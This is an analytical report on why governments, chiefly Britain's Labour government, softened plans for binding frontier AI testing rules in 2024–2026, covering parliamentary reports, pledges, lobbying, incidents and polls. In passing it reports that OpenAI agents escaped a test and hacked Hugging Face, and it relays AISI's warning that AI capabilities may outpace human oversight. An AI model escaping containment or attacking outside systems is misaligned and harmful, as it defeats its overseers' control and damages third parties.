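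The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it becomes law, developers will not know what they must do until ministers have consulted and written the regulations.

### Ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines Reynolds's department, opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind before questioning AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, the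 committee's Labour chair, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published its report *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The committee praised AISI but identified ten gaps in Britain's rules and made recommendations on each. The second and third columns below give an example of a rule that would fill each gap and its place on the scale.

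| Gap | A rule that would fill it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Limits that ministers set and Parliament approves | None of its own |
| No statutory power to obtain models | A right for AISI to demand a model | 4, if it applies before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside checks on what a developer reports | 3 or 4, depending on the timing |
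| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | Security duties for unreleased models | None of its own |
| No safety evidence before release | A duty to give officials that evidence before launch | 3 |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A deadline for telling an authority | 3 |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | An order stopping a release | 5 |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Extra precautions before a developer publishes an open-weight model | Depends on the precaution |
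| Weak liability and redress | Clearer rights to sue a developer | None of its own |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, with a confidential channel | None of its own |

Three of these gaps concern testing directly. A statutory right of access to models would let AISI run its own tests without asking permission, but AISI would have to find any danger itself in the time it had. A duty to provide safety evidence would shift more of that work to the developer, which knows the model best and would have to explain before launch why it considered the model safe. Independent verification would check that explanation, since a company could leave out an unfavourable test or overstate its safeguards.

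Access to models, evidence from developers and a power to stop releases would work best together. AISI had struggled to finish testing some models in 2026, so access alone would not guarantee useful results. Testers could use the developer's evidence to decide where to look, and use their access to check whether that evidence was true. But neither access nor evidence would prevent a release that officials thought unsafe. The case for a power to stop releases is that, as the committee pointed out, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

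Such a power needs a standard, and the committee put definitions of acceptable risk first on its list. Britain has little agreement on which to base them. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks to accept. That is right in principle, but a minister would still have to turn "acceptable" into a test that a company could pass or fail.

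The committee also argued that safety rules could help the economy, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is plausible after a year of escaped agents. The committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in British labour productivity, which it converted into as much as £38 billion of extra output annually. The lower estimate would be worth roughly £12 billion. These figures measure the possible gains from using AI, not the effect of regulating it or how much trust a testing law would create.

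It proposed combining targeted rules with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and did not present a testing law as sufficient. It also acknowledged that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Reynolds soon used the same fact to argue against legislating.

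### Where the opposition parties stood

A select committee's report does not commit its members' parties, even when three parties have seats on the committee. The opposition parties' own statements are less specific than the committee's list of ten gaps.

The Liberal Democrats had pressed ministers hardest for a law, through Victoria Collins in May and Charlie Maynard, a member of Byrne's committee, in July. In their questions to Narayan, they supported some binding rule but did not specify its level. In 2024 the party had wanted common international standards for testing, close to what Burnham later proposed.

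Conservatives still had no agreed position. In the Lords debate of 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Holmes, who wanted a law covering all sectors, asked for labels on AI content. He quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient". But the Conservatives' last general election manifesto had relied on the voluntary system Sunak created, so they would find it awkward to attack Reynolds for keeping it.

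In their programmes for the last general election, in 2024, the Greens, the SNP and Reform UK proposed no specific duty on frontier developers. The Greens did promise to align with Europe, and keeping that promise would have more effect now because the EU AI Act's duties on these companies have since come into force.

### Burnham's four principles

Burnham gave his fullest account of his own policy on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He had just received a letter from AISI, whose scientists believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

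He added that, according to the National Cyber Security Centre, organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He took this as a sign that "something is changing", but he did not give the underlying numbers, and better detection could account for part of such a rise.

Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles:

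- people must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies;
- governments and developers should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

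The second and third principles would reach levels 3 and 4 if Britain wrote them into law and the checks came before release. Burnham instead offered them as the start of an international conversation. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he planned to use it to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported his central demand that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

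The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build most frontier models, so an agreement there would cover far more than a British law could. But the G20 cannot make laws, and Trump still opposed legislation at home. The Bletchley summit had already produced an agreement on voluntary testing. The Compact would improve on that agreement only if governments promised to put the duties into their own laws, or at least agreed on deadlines and what access testers should have.

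Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether companies would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can sincerely want common rules and still guard its secrets. The redactions show why anyone promising independent checks has to specify who decides what the public may read.

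### Reynolds's refusal

Within a week the debate had shifted from principles to legislation. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for pre-release testing to become the norm. On 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that Britain should not make independent testing a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

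Metreweli and Reynolds did not directly contradict each other, because testing can become normal without a law. AISI already tests most of the leading American models by agreement. But a norm needs a way to deal with a company that ignores it, and Reynolds did not offer one. Metreweli is an intelligence chief and does not speak for Labour, but her view shows that concern about untested models had reached the top of the security services.

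Reynolds gave three reasons. He said no country could pass such a law on its own, that competition between the United States and China drove much of the race, and that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". As Corbett reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear.

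Supporters of a law want officials to learn of dangers earlier and have some power to respond. Few expect it to remove the risks. Reynolds also said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules, but this overstates Britain's weakness. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell to British customers. The government's own cyber clause was based on the assumption that Britain could regulate foreign developers through the customers who depend on them.

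Reynolds's argument about acting alone was stronger. South Korea and the European Union have binding duties for frontier developers, but neither requires an independent test before every release. Australia has proposed evaluation duties but has not yet introduced a bill. Reynolds therefore had no example of companies either complying with such a rule or leaving a country because of it.

### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

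Reynolds's warning about access could mean that British customers might get new models late or not at all, or that AISI might lose its early access to unreleased models. The evidence differs for these two risks.

The best figures on how customers are affected come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that compared model releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Smith reports that it found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

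Smith attributes the delays to regulatory friction. Britain had no frontier testing law, so something else must explain the seven delays there, perhaps data protection rules or a company's ordinary commercial plans. The AI Act may explain some of the four extra delays in the EU, but the EU also has other technology laws that Britain lacks. The study appeared no more than 12 weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers, so it shows little about how companies behave once officials start enforcing the rules.

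A British law may also be riskier than the EU comparison suggests. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company might accept duties to sell there that it would not accept for Britain alone. Britain could reduce the risk of companies withholding products by asking for the same documents they already prepare for the EU. It would be harder to persuade them to accept a separate British test before every release.

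Even a short delay can do harm when a model helps defend computer systems. Smith's example is a weakness found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If attackers get a new model weeks before British defenders do, a law that caused the delay could make the country less safe. The government's pilots strengthen this argument, since Britain now uses frontier models to repair its own systems. A testing law could address this risk by giving trusted defenders early access while the tests continued.

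Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Britain could reduce that risk by keeping AISI separate from the regulator, as Australia plans to do with its own institute.

The voluntary system had not protected this access either. AISI lost its early look at Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request in September. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, so negotiation seems to have restored at least some of the access.

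That episode supports Reynolds in one respect, because a British law could not have overridden an American order to withhold the model. Parliament could write an exception for such cases, or let AISI accept results from CAISI, its American counterpart, but either would weaken the guarantee that made a law attractive.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, and companies have accepted conditions elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed Europe's code of practice, and OpenAI told Australian MPs in October that it would support compulsory incident reporting. Since they were willing to accept those duties, they are unlikely to leave Britain over a similar one, but this is weaker evidence of how they would react to a British test that could delay a launch.

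Reynolds's argument is fairly strong against the strictest proposal, a compulsory test that Britain alone would design and run before every release. It is weak against a duty to report incidents, publish a safety framework or hand over existing test results, because the same companies already do much of this under European law or American state law. Any of those duties would put Britain at level 2 or 3 and could fulfil the manifesto's promise of binding regulation. Reynolds did not explain why Labour should not start with one of them.

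## What explains the shifts: office, dependence on developers, money, incidents and voters

British Labour is one of several parties that softened a proposal for frontier AI rules. In the table below, numbers in brackets are levels on the scale of obligation. A question mark means that the party never settled the wording or timing that would determine the level, or that the proposal may not have committed the whole party. The rows for California and New York compare the bill legislators passed with the law the governor accepted, because the government did not change between the two.

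| Party | Before the election | After it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Britain | Promise of binding rules, 2024 (2 to 5?) | Planned a bill on access to models but never introduced it (4?) | Voluntary tests (1); powers pending in the cyber bill (3?) |
| Conservatives, Britain | Voluntary tests, 2024 (1) | Lost office | No agreed position |
| Republicans, US | Promise to repeal Biden's order, 2024 | Repealed it and kept voluntary tests (1) | Voluntary tests (1); incident reports announced (3?) |
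| Democrats, US | Reporting duty in force (3), but a weaker platform (1), 2024 | Lost office | Plans for independent testing (4?) |
| Democrats, California | Bill with a duty to prevent critical harm, 2024 (2 and 3) | Disclosure law without that duty (2 and 3) | In force |
| Democrats, New York | Bill banning unreasonably risky releases, 2025 (2 and 3) | Law without the ban (2 and 3) | Duties begin in January 2027 |
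| European People's Party | Voted for the AI Act, 2024 (3, part of 5) | Delayed other parts of the Act, kept the frontier duties | In force |
| Liberals, Canada | AIDA, 2022 (2 and 3, part of 5) | Did not revive it | Voluntary code (1) |
| Democratic Party, South Korea | Voted for the AI Basic Act, 2024 (3, part of 5) | Kept it but paused fines | In force, without fines |
| LDP, Japan | Project team's outline, 2024 (3?) | Law without penalties (1) | Unchanged (1) |
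| Labor, Australia | Ten guardrails, 2024 (3?) | Dropped them (1) | Six duties proposed (4?), none yet law (1) |

Five national parties, one each in Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia, backed binding duties before an election and governed after it. Of these countries, only South Korea has such duties in force.

### How often parties keep their promises

This record looks poor because parties usually keep more promises than voters expect. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Governing parties at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges.

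An earlier draft (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) explains the method and gives detailed figures for a slightly smaller set of pledges. The researchers counted only promises they could check, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify. Seven researchers independently judged whether parties had fulfilled the same 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, and any two of them agreed 93% of the time on average.

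The governing parties studied in the draft at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. In Britain, where every government studied was a single-party majority, the figure was 86% (494 of 575). Parties kept 89% of pledges to leave things as they were, and without those pledges the overall figure falls to about 56%. A promise to continue voluntary testing is therefore easier to keep than a promise to pass a new law.

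Sharing power made the largest difference to whether parties fulfilled their pledges. The odds that a majority coalition would fulfil a pledge were about a third of those for a single party with a majority, after the researchers allowed for factors such as economic growth. A pledge with an 86% chance under one party would have roughly a 68% chance under a coalition. But single parties without a majority did about as well as those with one. In a minority government that lasted just over a year from 2004, Canada's Liberals at least partly fulfilled 72% of their pledges. The Liberals' lack of a majority is therefore a weaker excuse for the loss of AIDA than it first appears.

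Too few parties have made promises about frontier AI to tell whether they are kept less often than other promises. Among the national parties in the table, only British Labour and the US Republicans are known to have won office on a programme with a testable promise about rules for frontier developers. The Republicans kept theirs with a presidential signature, while Labour needed to pass a bill to keep its promise. The guardrails, AIDA and the Japanese outline were government or party proposals, which do not count as election pledges under this method.

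Labour's failure to keep one of its AI pledges is not unusual, since British governments left about one pledge in seven entirely unfulfilled. The manifesto sentence on AI also pledged to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government kept that pledge at least in part.

In December 2026, Labour's pledge is fairly described as unfulfilled after 29 months, but not as broken. A delay becomes a broken promise when the government's term ends without action, or when its leaders rule out every measure that would have kept the promise. Labour's term has not ended, and although Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing, the manifesto promised only "binding regulation". On a generous reading, the powers in the cyber bill might partly fulfil that pledge.

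### Holding office

Governing may itself make parties cautious, because ministers answer for growth and investment and have to run whatever system they create. If so, we would expect parties to soften their proposals when they enter office and toughen them when they leave.

The broadest evidence comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to find 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work, and to record whether each speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. In the main check, which covered 538 speeches, the model's judgement of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

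In the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied, government parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment and adoption, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. The difference remained after they controlled for ideology, country and year, though they warn that it does not prove that entering government changes a party's views. The speeches were also about jobs, so they are only indirect evidence of parties' views on testing models for dangerous abilities.

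British Labour fits the pattern well. According to the University of York, Keir Starmer said in the summer of 2023 that Labour would set up an AI regulator, but he had not done so when he left office three years later. Two Democratic governors also fit. Newsom vetoed a bill that his own party's legislators had passed, then signed a separate, milder one a year later. Hochul signed New York's bill on condition that legislators weakened it. The national Democratic Party fits too, since it offered voters little on testing in 2024, when it held the White House, and began planning compulsory tests after losing it.

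But Canada's Liberals, Japan's LDP and Australian Labor were already in office when they drew up their strictest proposals, and Biden imposed his reporting duty as president. Entering government therefore cannot explain why these parties proposed strict rules or why three of them later dropped the rules. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that governments propose duties readily but become more cautious as those duties come closer to binding a company, because a finished law can drive away investors, while a consultation paper carries little risk for a minister.

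Governments also have limited time. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham, whose team was trying to fit it into plans for decentralisation and public services. A minister can neglect a testing law without objecting to it. Starmer's government twice postponed its bill, and ministers did not begin to argue that Britain didn't need one until the government's second year.

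### Left and right

Ideology is a better guide to what parties say about AI than to what they have enacted. Chueri and Törnberg found that, among radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten called it a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, and on balance preferred helping businesses and public services adopt AI over restricting it.

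That mixture may explain why the Labour parties of Britain and Australia could propose rules, drop them and, in Australia's case, propose them again. Each party already had supporters of both positions, so a new minister or a bad month could change which position prevailed without a change in the party's ideology.

The 2024 British manifestos divided along the usual left-right lines. Tucker recommended the Conservatives to voters who wanted "more unfettered innovation", and Labour or the Liberal Democrats to those who wanted innovation with guardrails. Voters' views seem to divide similarly. A research review by NatCen, the British social research organisation, cites early evidence that political ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does.

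Sunak's Conservatives and Starmer's Labour both stayed at level 1 in office. South Korea's two main parties passed the same law almost unanimously, and the Left was the only group in the European Parliament with a majority against the AI Act. In the United States, Democratic legislators have generally backed stricter rules than Republicans, but Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored one of the strictest testing bills in Congress.

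Parties may divide more clearly over other AI questions. When speakers in the parliamentary study asked for regulation or restriction, they most often raised copyright and protection for the creative industries (36.1%), followed by safeguards against job losses (27.2%). LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* (2025), an opinion article, warned that British voters might come to see AI policy as a choice between deregulating for growth and regulating to protect artists. Neither side has an obvious position on whether AISI should be able to demand access to a model.

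### Foreign developers and pressure from Washington

Governments have changed course under foreign economic pressure before. France's Socialists won the 1981 election on promises of nationalisation and redistribution, but within about two years adopted policies that suited international investors. If dependence on American AI companies has the same effect, the countries that rely on them most should be the least willing to regulate them.

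Reynolds himself made this argument when he said that Britain might lose access to frontier models. Canada's preference for an international board and New Zealand's reliance on existing law are also consistent with those countries having little power over the developers. The European Union can be stricter because its market is much larger.

Australia is the main difficulty for this explanation because it has proposed stricter rules than Britain, even though it has a smaller market and also buys its frontier models from abroad. One difference is that Britain could have lost AISI's early access to unreleased American models, while Australia had no comparable arrangement and could offer companies land and energy for data centres.

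Dependence can also make governments want more control. Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. Many urged their governments to act. In July, Albanese warned against leaving Australia's security to foreign monopolies. The British government spoke in the same terms that month but did not propose a testing law. Narayan, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, said nations had "a narrow window" to shape AI before it shaped them.

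If pressure from Washington explains the shifts, American allies should have retreated after Trump took office in January 2025, and several did. Britain reportedly delayed its bill in February, Japan passed its law without penalties in May, Canada's government under Carney turned towards growth that spring, and Australia dropped its guardrails in December.

Some of these retreats began before Trump took office. Canada's AIDA stalled in committee in 2024 and lapsed two weeks before his inauguration, and Japan's expert panel had advised ministers to rely on existing law where they could. The European Union kept its frontier AI duties despite American criticism, and Albanese announced his six duties while Trump was president. In Britain, only anonymous sources connect the first delay to Washington.

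Trump's repeal could also have influenced other countries without any threat. Once the country with most of the leading developers had dropped its reporting duty, ministers elsewhere could reasonably worry that their own rules would deter companies. The timing of a government's shift doesn't show whether it was giving in to American demands or competing for American investment.

### Lobbying and donations

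Lobbying is easier to trace, because drafts of a law can be compared with what companies asked for. The best example is California's SB 53. Legislators cut back its audits, fines and scope to address opponents' concerns. In 2023 France and Germany resisted binding rules for foundation models while their developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, were lobbying for lighter treatment.

A change that matches a company's request does not prove that lobbying worked, since a governor may already have agreed with the company. But when legislators make several specific changes that opponents requested, lobbying is a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in regulation.

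Companies do not always want the same rules, or get the ones they want. More than 40 European companies asked for a pause in both the high-risk rules and the frontier rules, but the EU later delayed only the high-risk rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 after its main provisions had become milder, and OpenAI told Australian MPs that it would support compulsory incident reports. In the American midterms, money linked to leading developers went to opposing sides, so it is hard to say which way donations would move policy.

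Personal links are even weaker evidence. Josh Simons, whom Manthorpe names as one of Burnham's main advisers on AI, used to work for Meta AI, but he has also written a book calling for governments to regulate technology platforms as "utilities for democracy".

### The incidents of 2026

Governments could react to an incident only once they knew about it. The table therefore uses the date each incident became public, which was sometimes months after it happened.

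| Period in 2026 | Incidents and warnings | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability (April) | King's Speech omits AI (13 May); Trump refuses to sign a 90-day review (21 May) |
| June and July | OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face (known by 24 July) | Trump orders voluntary 30-day reviews (2 June); US restricts Anthropic's new models (12 June); Albanese promises AI standards (15 July) |
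| August and September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic (8 September); Albanese reveals the Medicare breach (late September); a research firm reports attempts to hack a Canadian government site (30 September) | EU sends its first formal requests for information (24 August); US companies sign a voluntary commitment (end of September) |
| October | Former OpenAI and Anthropic staff give evidence to British MPs | US announces compulsory incident reports (9 October); Britain adds an AI clause to its cyber bill (19 October) |
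| November and December | Canada discloses an attack on its networks (30 November); Burnham describes AISI's warning about control (30 November) | Paris Call (9 November); Australia announces six duties (10 November); Britain rejects compulsory independent tests (6 December) |

Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation in a post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The reply made it harder for politicians to dismiss the warning as one unhappy employee's opinion.

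No government in the table changed its rules in the two weeks after Coxon resigned. His warning, the Medicare breach and the Canadian report all became public in September, so their effects are hard to separate. Three governments acted within six weeks of the end of that month, and their measures addressed the kinds of problems the incidents had raised. The United States announced incident reports, Britain sought powers to investigate AI security incidents, and Australia promised rapid reporting and independent evaluation. The incidents explain this emphasis on reporting and security better than a general swing towards regulation would.

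The dates alone prove little, because there were so many warnings in 2026 that almost any decision would have followed one within a few weeks. Albanese promised legislation before he knew about the breach. Trump weakened his planned review after Mythos showed what a model could do, and Britain refused compulsory testing only days after Burnham described AISI's warning. Incidents seem to help politicians who are already inclined to act, and to influence which duty they choose.

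### What voters say they want

YouGov asked people in Britain which rules should be in place to prevent "rogue AI outbreaks", and let them choose more than one. About 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems caused, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, 42% wanted independent audits before deployment, and 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes.

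Reynolds can therefore point out that fewer than half of the respondents chose the kind of duty he rejected. However, even fewer chose the voluntary system he kept. The gap between 61% and 42% also shows how much the wording matters, because people who want "stricter" testing do not all have the same rule in mind.

American surveys find that majorities in both parties want tighter control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers a nationally representative survey, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* breaks down the results by party. The Star-Telegram opinion article *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes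 a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours regulation.

| Survey | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC: 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Annenberg: US adults, 2026 | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should government create a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release? | 68% | 76% | 64% |

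Only the AI Policy Institute's question is about review before release, and Republicans supported such review by nearly two to one or more, depending on how many were undecided. The quoted wording omits Trump's main objections, delays and competition with China, and a question that included them might get a different answer. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

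These opinions may not change votes. AP-NORC found that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet only about half of Democrats preferred their own party on the issue, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Five weeks before the midterms, dissatisfaction with Trump had not led to much confidence in the Democrats on AI.

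Voters' trust in the government to regulate AI also depends on who governs. A February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats can want strict rules without trusting Trump's officials to administer them.

Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study of 2,774 adults, links worries about the speed of AI to movement between parties. Worried voters who still trust the state to act tend to go to the Greens, while those who lack that trust tend to go to Reform UK. These voters may have left Labour for other reasons, such as the cost of living, and also have been worried about AI. The only argument for regulation that appealed to both groups was that it would restrain the power of technology billionaires, and a party could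 make that argument without promising any testing.

Public opinion does not explain the retreats well. In December 2025, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that Britain and the EU were choosing lighter rules than they had planned, while research showed public support for stricter ones (Parker (2025), *Great (public) expectations*). In Australia, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones in Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), campaign research published two months after the government dropped its guardrails. But when the survey offered a balanced approach, that was the most popular choice, and only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute.

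Governments can ignore a popular policy for years if few people base their vote on it. The same surveys suggest that Albanese took little electoral risk when he reversed course, and that Labour would take little if it did the same.

### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

The eleven cases in the first table are not independent, because the same few companies lobbied in most of these places, every government watched Washington, and legislators copied one another's laws. If Trump's victory made British, Japanese and Australian ministers more cautious, for example, those three shifts have the same cause.

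Several explanations predict the same behaviour. Within seven months, Labour entered office, came to depend on AISI's access to American models and faced a hostile US administration. Any of these could have stopped its bill, and we can't observe what Labour would have done under a different president. Ministers' private papers would help more than another poll, because they might show which risk officials raised when they advised delay.

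The closest comparison is between Britain and Australia in late 2026. Both had centre-left governments with large majorities in the lower house, close ties to Washington and no legal duty on frontier developers. Australia chose to legislate, while Britain refused the main duty. Ideology and American pressure are unlikely to explain this difference fully, since both countries shared them. The comparison does not show whether the cause was the Medicare breach, Britain's fear of losing early access or the two prime ministers' own priorities.

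The table also omits countries where no party ever proposed frontier rules, so it exaggerates how often parties start out strict and then retreat. Australia's row may still change because Labor has not yet introduced its bill.
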